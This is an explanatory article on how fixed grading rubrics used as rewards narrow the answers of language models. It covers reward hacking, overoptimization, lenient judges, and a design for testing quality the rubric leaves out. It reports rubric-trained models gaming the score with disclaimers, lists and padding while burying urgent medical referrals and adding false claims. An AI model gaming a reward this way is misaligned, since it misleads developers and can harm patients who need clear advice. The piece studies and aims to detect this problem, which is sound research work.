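# How fixed grading rubrics narrow the outputs of language models, and how to detect and limit it

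## What a grading rubric rewards and what it leaves out

A grading rubric is a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each, that a grader uses to mark a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use them to test models and, more recently, to train them. For language models, the grader is normally a second model, called the judge. The judge marks which criteria an answer meets, and a program adds up the weights of those criteria. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with high totals.

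A rubric's total score counts only what its criteria check, so truth, brevity and relevance earn nothing unless a criterion covers them. Unrubricated quality is anything that makes an answer good but that no criterion checks. Narrowing is a shift in a model's outputs toward what the rubric rewards, at the expense of unrubricated quality or variety. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed rubric, one whose criteria and weights stay the same throughout training, encourages narrowing. A shortcut that earns credit once keeps earning it at every later step.

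### Why use a rubric at all

For some tasks, a computer can check the answer by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Medical advice can't be checked this way, because two good replies to the same patient may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad reply may look much like either. Developers can train a reward model, which learns from many pairs of answers which ones people prefer, but reward models tend to pick up on surface features such as length and formatting. Developers can also ask a judge for an overall mark out of ten, but that mark doesn't show what the judge based it on.

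In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. They then trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the resulting scores and compared it with the same model trained on plain marks out of ten. The best rubric method gave relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is better evidence that the model improved, because each question has a right answer. HealthBench is scored by rubric, so a gain there could include some narrowing.

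### From verdicts to a score

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment. An analytic rubric scores each dimension separately, such as accuracy or tone, and an atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a statement that is true or false of the answer. The atomic form suits training because a program can add up yes-or-no verdicts.

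Those verdicts depend a good deal on wording. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to its judges. The judge receives the user's prompt, the answer and all the criteria in one call, and returns an explanation and a verdict for each criterion. The answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, except that one item is enough from a list that follows "such as", "for example" or "including". Under these instructions, an answer that names only migraine satisfies "names possible causes, including migraine and meningitis" but not "names migraine and meningitis as possible causes".

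The usual score is a normalised weighted sum. Write $w_k$ for the weight of criterion $k$, and let $s_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The score of an answer is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with seven criteria and a prompt with twenty are on the same scale. Scoring each criterion separately and then taking a weighted sum is called additive aggregation. Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. In Mahmoud and colleagues' version of the formula, an answer earns the absolute value of a fault's weight if it avoids the fault and nothing otherwise, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights.

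### A worked example

Suppose a person tells a chatbot that they have a stiff neck and a violent headache that came on suddenly an hour ago. The rubric for grading the reply has five criteria. Answer A only tells the person to get to a hospital now, which meets one criterion. Answer B meets the other four but doesn't tell the person to go to a hospital.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
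|---|---|---|---|
| Refers the person to urgent care | 5 | met | not met |
| Names three possible causes | 3 | not met | met |
| Gives advice on hydration | 2 | not met | met |
| Includes a disclaimer | 2 | not met | met |
| Uses headings | 1 | not met | met |
| Score | 13 | 5/13 (38%) | 8/13 (62%) |

The worse answer wins even though the judge has made no mistake and the most important criterion carries the largest weight. For A to win, the referral would need a weight above 8, the total of the other four items. In general, an additive score protects one essential item against every combination of lesser ones only if that item weighs more than all the others together. Ordinary weighting schemes cannot meet this condition. In a rubric of at least seven items with whole-number weights from 1 to 5, for example, the essential item can weigh at most 5, while the others add up to at least 6.

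One of Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics shows the same weakness. The prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The textbook formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. Of the rubric's seven items, two are marked essential, including the one that requires stating the dose of 150. The researchers' additive scoring gives essential items a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so an answer that satisfies everything except the dose scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81 percent. The researchers told the model that wrote the rubrics that a response without an essential item is "invalid", but additive scoring can only deduct that item's weight.

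### How training uses the score

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is the training method in all the rubric experiments above. The model in training is called the policy. For each prompt the policy produces a group of answers, 16 in Gunjal and colleagues' runs, and the judge scores each one. The program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage:

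$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

An update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how far one update can go, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. GRPO uses the group's average reward as the expected reward, whereas PPO, an older method, needs a second model of about the same size as the policy to estimate it.

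For the headache question, one such step might compare a group of four answers. Answer A scores 5/13, two answers like B score 8/13 each, and one that matches B but has no headings scores 7/13. The mean is 7/13. Answer A gets an advantage of about −1.6, the two answers like B get about +0.8 each, and the one without headings gets zero. The policy therefore becomes less likely to send the person to hospital and more likely to use headings.

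The advantage depends only on differences between answers in the same group. Yang and colleagues prove that the denominator of the score cancels out of the advantage, since every answer in the group shares it. By the same algebra, a criterion also cancels if all the answers get the same verdict on it. If none of the sampled answers mentions urgent care, the criterion for that referral has no effect on the advantage, whatever its weight. An error that no criterion covers isn't scored at all, but such errors can still become more common if longer answers meet more criteria and also contain more mistakes.

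### When the measure becomes the target

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell described the same problem with school tests. He wrote that achievement tests may be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but that once scores become the goal, the tests "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort the teaching. Preset marking criteria raise a stronger concern, because a pupil who has them can tailor the work to each one. A language model can be trained with a rubric it never sees. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the policy received only the user's prompt, and the criteria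 influenced it only through the rewards.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for learned reward models. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, and then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score continued to rise. The same thing happened with best-of-n selection, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the language model.

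They also found formulas for the curves. Let $d$ be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from their starting values. The gold score follows $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ for best-of-n selection and $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ for reinforcement learning, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, $d = \alpha/\beta$.

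Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls, rather than levelling off, mainly because optimisation produces answers outside the range that the small reward model learned to score. If the small model's score were just the gold score plus random noise, harder optimisation would still raise the gold score under fairly mild assumptions, though by less than the small model's score suggested. They give the example of length. Where longer answers are usually better, a reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores, and optimisation keeps adding words past the point where they help. A rubric can go wrong in the same way. For example, an answer that names three plausible causes of a headache is better than one that names none, but an answer that names thirty is probably worse than either.

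They acknowledge that the gold score in their experiment came from another model, so the experiment did not measure any difference between that model's scores and what people want. Still, the pattern of a rise and then a fall in the true score has held up. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch beyond the peak, where a higher proxy reward means a lower true one. For rubrics, the proxy is the rubric score that training maximises. Yang and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues and *MetaRubric* (2026) all report runs in which this score kept rising after a stronger judge's score or the score on an outside benchmark had started to fall.

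### Three kinds of narrowing

A falling score from a stronger judge shows that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't identify the problem. "Narrowing" can refer to three separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The judge may mark a criterion as met when the answer does not meet it. Answer B might close with "see a doctor if this does not improve", and a lenient judge might accept that as urgent referral. B would then score 13/13, even though the person stays at home. An overclaim occurs when the training judge, whose verdicts produce the reward, marks a criterion as met and a reference judge rejects it. The reference judge is a stronger model or panel used only for evaluation. *MetaRubric* uses the term "vacuous credit" for the extreme case where the required content is missing altogether. Mahmoud and colleagues look for overclaims by keeping the prompts, answers and rubrics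 the same and changing only the judge, so that any gap between the two scores comes from the judging. The reference judge is also a language model and makes its own mistakes, but a wide gap suggests that the training judge should be improved or that the criteria should leave less room for interpretation.

A different judge would not fix B's original 8/13, because that score correctly applied a poor rubric. It also would not help if B had made up one of its causes, as long as the rubric requires three causes but does not require them to be real. Detecting these problems takes a test that does not rely on the training rubric. One option is a rubric-free comparison, in which a judge who has not seen the criteria says which of two answers is better. Another is to grade the answers on criteria held out of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric-free and rubric-based judging can favour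 opposite models even after training with a strong judge, so using a good judge does not ensure that the rubric is good.

In that case, the fix is to change the criteria and weights, and it can take more than one penalty. If the headache rubric also listed the fault "names a cause that does not exist", with a weight of −3, Answers A and B would both score 8/16, even though only B invents a cause. Some penalties in real rubrics do not concern errors. The one pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric takes off a point for failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, so it works as another reward for including something.

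Answers can also become alike while each remains acceptable on its own. The judge marks them one at a time, so if every criterion concerns a single answer, even a perfect judge with a perfect rubric would give a hundred copies of one good answer the same average score as a hundred different answers of equal merit. Detecting this loss of variety requires comparing many answers with one another, both for the same prompt and across prompts. Yang and colleagues found that late in training against a fixed rubric, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. When they kept the same rubric and judge but varied which criteria counted at each step, the model's outputs stayed more diverse.

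## Setting up a test that can see quality outside the rubric

Developers usually test a trained model on prompts it did not see in training. For a model trained against rubrics, this shows whether its new habits carry over to new prompts, but not whether the habits are good. Suppose a developer trains a model on the headache rubric and thousands like it, then tests it on a thousand new medical questions. The same language model wrote the rubrics for both sets under the same instructions, so the new rubrics also give most of their weight to causes, general advice and disclaimers. A model that has learned to include these will score well on the new questions even if it no longer tells anyone to go to hospital. Testing on ten thousand questions would make the score more precise but would still not reveal this problem.

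Testing with rubrics from another source doesn't always reveal narrowing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. The model was then tested on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics. Training raised its HealthBench score but lowered its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria. A test for narrowing therefore has to change the type of criteria or do without them.

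### Five comparisons

Each comparison below changes one part of the grading. The untrained model goes through the same tests, since a score for the trained model alone doesn't show what training changed.

| Comparison | What changes | What a loss or gap points to |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers and rubric, stronger judge | The judge | Errors by the training judge |
| Same answers and judge, held-out criteria | The criteria | Something the rubric omits |
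| Trained against untrained answers, no rubric | The judge sees no criteria | An overall loss, cause unknown |
| Benchmark with an answer key | A program replaces the judge | Lost knowledge or reasoning |
| Human experts | People replace the judge | Errors that model judges share |

Mahmoud and colleagues used three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as reference judges. They counted an overclaim by the training judge only when all three rejected the criterion. If even one of them is too lenient, the training judge's error isn't counted, so the total is probably too low.

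Judges also disagree before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its main evaluation judge, with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training judge. For 27.5 percent of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite accepted the untrained model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it. After training, the figure was between 44 and 46 percent. Only the increase can be an effect of training, but a developer who graded only the trained model would have attributed all the disagreement to training.

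### Reserving criteria before training

Scoring answers on held-out criteria tests for omissions from the rubric. The same judge scores the same answers on both sets of criteria, so if a model gains on the training rubric and loses on the held-out criteria, the difference comes from what the criteria cover.

The ProRubric experiments used HealthBench for this purpose because it has two kinds of criteria. Most are specific to one conversation and describe a good reply to it. The other 34 are "consensus" criteria, written by practising clinicians, which recur across conversations and fall under seven themes, including emergency referrals, hedging and communication. The researchers kept the consensus criteria out of training. About two of them apply to each of the 3,671 conversations, and they concern whether the reply gets the decision right for the person asking. For example, when a parent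 writes only that a baby has a fever, one criterion requires that the reply not bury the referral in a long text. A policy can't meet that criterion by adding material, as it can with many of the conversation-specific ones.

Most developers don't have a set like this. The easiest substitute is to set aside a random quarter of each rubric's criteria. That can catch a policy that has learned to satisfy particular items, but the reserved quarter has the same gaps as the full rubric. It won't cover invented causes, for example, if the full rubric doesn't. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the test further, because training on "advises urgent care" also teaches the policy to meet "tells the person to go to hospital".

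Ideally, people who haven't seen the training rubric should write the reserved criteria. They should focus on what a list of contents tends to miss, such as whether the main advice is right, whether the claims are true and whether the answer includes anything the reader doesn't need. The developer should then remove any reserved criterion that restates one from training.

General criteria can work where nobody has written specific ones. To compare medicine, science, dialogue and writing, the researchers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applied the same four criteria to 200 prompts in each field:

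- The answer deals with the main request before anything supplementary.
- It takes account of what the user has said about their situation.
- It includes only material that helps, without repetition.
- It separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

They fixed this evaluation before training had finished, so they could not choose criteria to suit the final models.

A held-out criterion stops being an independent test once it becomes part of the reward. In one experiment, the same researchers gave every training rubric an extra criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The researchers left this criterion out of ProRubric because it measures nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. Repeatedly picking checkpoints by their held-out score causes a milder form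 of the same problem, so it helps to keep another set of criteria for one final test.

Held-out scores should also be read alongside the ordinary rubric score. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria but 26.6 on the full HealthBench rubrics, which the researchers attribute to cautious answers that miss most requirements. If training makes such a model more thorough but less focused, we can't tell from the two scores alone whether its answers have become worse overall.

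### Comparing answers without a rubric

In a rubric-free comparison, judges aren't told which model wrote each answer. They give a single verdict on overall quality, which can show that one model's answers are worse but not why. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also had their judges rate each answer from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety.

The order of the answers can affect the judge's verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the ratings. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counted an answer as the winner only if the judge chose it in both orders. Length can also affect the verdict. In that study, the rubric-trained medical model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. To compare two trained models, the study generated both sets of answers again with a limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so neither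 model could win by writing beyond the limit, though the answers could still differ in length.

The instructions given to the judge can change which model ranks first. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained with rewards designed to discourage unnecessary or false content. Each was compared with the untrained model under two sets of judge instructions. On medical prompts, one model won 20.7 percent of comparisons under the first set and 88.6 percent under the second. Another went from 14.3 to 65.2 percent. The paper's own method, FORK, won 68.0 and 84.8 percent, and the paper concludes that it is robust to the choice of instructions. That is fair for FORK, but the model that reached 88.6 percent rose from fourth to first among the five with results under both sets.

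The first set of instructions, from Mahmoud and colleagues, tells the judge to count false claims and to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it also closely describes how rubric-trained answers tend to differ from untrained ones, so it makes a verdict for the untrained model more likely. Ryu and colleagues did not report results under the second set for models trained on rubric coverage alone, so we don't know whether those models would still lose under different instructions.

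Two judges can also disagree under the same instructions. In the science part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna each compared 300 pairs of answers from three training runs.

| Judge | Untrained model wins | No decision | Trained model wins | Untrained model's share of decided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 | 90.3% |

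The percentages are averages over the three runs and leave out undecided pairs. This overstates GPT-5.6-luna's preference for the untrained model, which it favoured in only about half of all pairs. Even so, a developer using only one judge would have reported either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

The trained model's science answers were more complete but less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the loss of focus. When it graded the answers separately for needless material and repetition, it passed at most 1 percent of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained answers they had beaten. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the added completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A third judge would not settle that trade-off, because the right balance depends on what the readers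 need. The developer should decide on the balance before the test and write it into the judge's instructions, or ask some of the intended readers.

### Benchmarks with an answer key

A lenient judge or a long answer can't raise the score on a benchmark with an answer key. The ProRubric experiments included one such benchmark, MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions. A lower score on it after training would suggest that training had damaged the model's knowledge or its ability to use it. A steady score is weaker evidence that the model's answers are still good, since a model can pick the right diagnosis from a list and still make it hard to find when writing to a patient.

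Small benchmarks are also noisy. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so each one is worth about half a percentage point. The researchers compared ProRubric with ordinary rubric training in three pairs of runs, and the differences on this benchmark were −3.5, −5.6 and +6.6 points.

A rising score can mislead too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of them from memory, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. Researchers still dispute this explanation, but using a benchmark newer than the model's training data rules out memorised questions.

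### Checking the judges against experts

Three of the five comparisons use a language model as the judge, and different models can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that when Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with reasoning judges, those models' answers also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. They also cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, because their errors were correlated.

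A standard formula gives a sense of the scale. If the errors of every two judges have correlation $\rho$, then the average of $n$ judges is as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.6.

Agreement with human experts is therefore a better check than agreement among models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with about 3,200 expert verdicts per field, on answers to 100 medical and 100 science prompts. They scored each judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies criteria that are met and how well it identifies criteria that are not, with 100 as a perfect score.

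| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, weaker training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, stronger training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4, panel | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, panel | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, panel | 80.9 | 81.3 |

The panel has a clear advantage over GPT-4o-mini but hardly any over GPT-OSS-120B, so these results give little reason to trust the panel over GPT-OSS-120B when the two disagree. In a separate test, the panel members agreed with one another on 95 to 97 percent of criteria, but the experts' verdicts suggest that this agreement isn't strong evidence of accuracy. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo, so the results don't show how well the judges handle answers from a model trained against a rubric.

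Experts disagree, so a judge's score needs to be compared with theirs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a judge on 29,511 pairs of answers and criteria that physicians had labelled. On a similar measure with a maximum of 1, the judge scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. The judge matched the physicians on the theme of emergency referrals (0.65 each) but scored well below them on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

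The researchers argue that these errors limit how closely the scores follow physicians' opinions but don't affect comparisons between models, because the same judge grades every model. This is true only if the judge is equally accurate on all the models' answers. Training changes the length and content of answers, and judges differ in how they score those changes. On the physicians' criteria, ordinary rubric training lowered the model's score by 8.2 points when Doubao-lite was the judge and by 28.1 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was. Experts should therefore grade answers from both the trained and the untrained model.

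A small expert sample can also help before training begins. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for training a model to rewrite search queries in fields such as finance. Experts grade about 100 rewritten queries, good and bad, and explain their grades. The developers turn the explanations into a rubric and check that a judge using it ranks the queries as the experts did. This check uses the same queries the experts graded to produce the rubric, so a new sample would be a stricter test.

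### A minimum design

No agreed standard exists for such a test. The numbers below are a reasonable minimum in light of the studies above.

- Run all five comparisons on the trained and the untrained model, with the same sampling settings and length limit. Leave out the answer-key benchmark only if the subject has none.
- Use at least 300 prompts in each subject for the rubric-free comparison. Near an even split, the 95 percent margin of error is about $98/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points for $n$ decided pairs. That is 6 points for 300 pairs but 8 for the 166 that GPT-5.6-luna decided in science. If a judge fails to return a grade for one model, drop that prompt for all of them.
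- Train at least three times with different random seeds, and more if the results vary widely. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7 percent of decided pairs, with a standard deviation of 13.2 points across three seeds. A 95 percent interval based on those seeds runs from about 33 to 98 percent, which doesn't rule out an even split. Mahmoud and colleagues trained once per configuration, so their error margins cover differences between prompts but not between runs.
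- Use judges from at least two families, neither of them the training judge's. If possible, avoid the family that wrote the rubrics as well. Compare how the judges rank the models rather than their raw scores. GPT-5.6-luna gave the untrained model 33.7 on the physicians' criteria and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave it 54.1, yet their rankings of eleven models were similar, with a correlation of 0.84.
- Show each pair of answers in both orders, or randomise the order if the budget allows only one. Report wins, losses and undecided pairs separately.
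- Record the length of every answer, and repeat the rubric-free comparison under a tighter common limit if the lengths differ greatly.
- Have experts grade answers to at least 100 prompts from both models. At least two experts should grade each answer, so that their agreement with each other can serve as a benchmark for the judges.
- Before training, write down the held-out criteria, the judges' instructions and the result that would count as a failure. The ProRubric researchers did this for one of their experiments, which required a lead of at least 10 points over ordinary rubric training at one setting and at least 5 at another. ProRubric led by 11.1 and 4.3 points, and they reported that it had missed the second target.

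## What training against a fixed rubric has done to answers

Three studies from 2026 trained small open models against fixed rubrics and then checked the answers independently of the training score. All three used GRPO with additive aggregation and took rubrics from RubricHub. They looked for different kinds of damage. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-free comparisons, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used held-out criteria, and Yang and colleagues had a stronger judge grade answers throughout training against rubrics from other benchmarks.

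### More complete answers that judges rated lower

Mahmoud and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to answer questions, so "untrained" here means only that it had no rubric training. They trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with five passes through each set. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched those of the reference panel's majority on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts matched on 92 percent in both subjects.

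The most detailed results come from the medical run with the stronger judge. The panel of three reference judges preferred the final checkpoint to the untrained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when judging without it. The judges and answers were the same both times, so the reversal comes from whether the judges used the rubric.

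The table gives the rubric-free judges' average ratings, on their scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three judges gave the trained model lower marks for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The overall rating fell by 1.39 with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and by 0.74 with Claude Opus 4.6. Conciseness fell the most, which some readers may not mind, but the drop in correctness is harder to dismiss in medical advice.

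The researchers also sorted 12,956 criteria by what they check and measured how often the answers met each type.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
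| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The share of presence criteria met (the first five rows) rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria met (the last two rows) fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The gain was largest for disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing much about the case. Specific statements gained less, but they are weighted so heavily that they account for nearly half of the rise in the total score. The model therefore learned to supply more of the content listed in the rubrics, and the higher rubric score was warranted.

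### More errors because there are more claims

The average answer in this run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see what the extra text contained, Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. Both the number of claims and the number of false claims rose.

Among answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01). The comparison has to stay within each prompt because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors, so pooling all the prompts would make it look as if meeting more criteria went with fewer errors.

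These figures suggest that the trained model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. The judges' correctness scale counts errors (a 5 means one or two false claims, and a 3 means three or four), so an answer three times as long would score lower even if the model were just as accurate per claim. The extra mistakes can still harm a patient, but a developer could remove many of them by shortening the answers. A model that had become less accurate per claim would need a different remedy. The researchers note that their correlations do not establish what caused the extra claims.

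### A better judge reduces the loss

Mahmoud and colleagues separately compared rubric-free quality across all four runs. Their figures should not be mixed with the panel averages above.

| Run | Change in overall rating | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker judge | −2.26 | 4.1 times |
| Medicine, stronger judge | −0.95 | 2.8 times |
| Science, weaker judge | −1.65 | 2.4 times |
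| Science, stronger judge | −0.31 | 1.6 times |

Using the stronger judge cut the loss of quality by more than half in both subjects, but the science model trained with it still won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons with its untrained version. Longer answers alone don't explain the loss, because the science run with the weaker judge lengthened its answers less than the medical run with the stronger judge but lost more quality. The weaker judge credited many criteria that the answers did not meet, so some of the text added under that judge probably wasn't what the rubric required.

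In the stronger-judge medical run, the HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 31.6 percent on a fixed set of 1,000 conversations, so the score would not have revealed the problem. But when the panel compared answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 407 (57 percent) of the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods.

This loss is smaller than on the researchers' own test prompts, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The effects may be weaker because the answers grew less on these prompts, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The researchers instead link the weaker effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which give more weight to absence criteria. That weighting could affect the rubric scores, but it is a less likely explanation overall because the rubric-free judges were not given those rubrics and the model had been trained on different ones.

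### A larger loss on physicians' criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with newer models and different judges. Its researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with each of three random seeds, using Doubao-mini as the training judge. The score on the full HealthBench rubrics, which the paper calls coverage, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. The score on the held-out physicians' criteria, which it calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness fell with all three seeds, ending at 24.3, 28.4 and 25.1. With the larger Qwen3-8B, it fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

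DeepSeek-V4-Pro assigned those scores. With GPT-5.6-luna as the judge, the smaller model's score also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4. The drop was much smaller with Doubao-lite, as described earlier. The exact size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the score fell with all three judges.

The trained model wrote 10,890 characters in reply to the parent who said only that a baby had a fever. The reply failed the criterion against burying the referral and the one that requires asking for missing details or giving advice for each likely situation. In another case, the model correctly advised calling 911, but only after 2,165 characters, so the person who needed that advice could have missed it.

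### Does length explain the loss?

The trained model's medical answers were far longer, so length is the obvious possible explanation. The researchers tested this by halving the response limit from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens. In other runs, they added a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from its starting version. GRPO usually includes this penalty, but their ordinary training left it out. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its strength.

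| Training | Physicians' criteria | Full HealthBench rubrics | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.005$ | 25.8 | 28.8 | 12,700 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.01$ | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty, $\beta = 0.04$ | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

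Cutting the answers by 42 percent recovered only about one point on the physicians' criteria, and the researchers conclude that length is not the cause. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment shows only that trimming very long answers to long ones helps little. It didn't test what would happen if rubric training kept answers near the untrained model's length.

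Another model provides better evidence that something besides length matters. The researchers trained it on the same criteria, word for word, but gave credit for a group of criteria only when an answer met all of them. Its answers averaged 10,400 characters, far longer than those of the length-limited model, yet it scored 34.9 on the physicians' criteria. Two models can therefore both write very long answers and differ in how well they handle the main decision.

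The two weaker KL penalties removed more than half of the gain on the full rubrics and left the loss on the physicians' criteria almost unchanged. At $\beta = 0.04$, the loss shrank from 28.1 points to 4.8, and the model kept about a third of its gain on the full rubrics. The researchers therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that this penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. It could be a good tradeoff for a developer who cares most about the physicians' criteria. But the useful range of $\beta$ appears narrow, and a developer could not find it without held-out criteria.

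The third control tested whether the training material caused the problem. RubricHub includes answers that were each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate about 26,000 of these answers, with no rubric reward. Its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 62.5 to 75.6. Qwen3-4B also scored 35.1 on HealthBench, compared with 31.9 after ordinary rubric training.

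This result shows that rubrics can help pick good answers even when training against them does damage. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes against the rubric much less than hundreds of training steps do, and during those steps the policy can learn patterns that none of the original six answers had. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the fine-tuned model learned from finished answers in all four subjects. Its gains may owe as much to the quality of those answers as to the rubric that selected them. Fine-tuning also lowered the smaller model's MedQA score by 5.7 points and the larger model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12.0 points.

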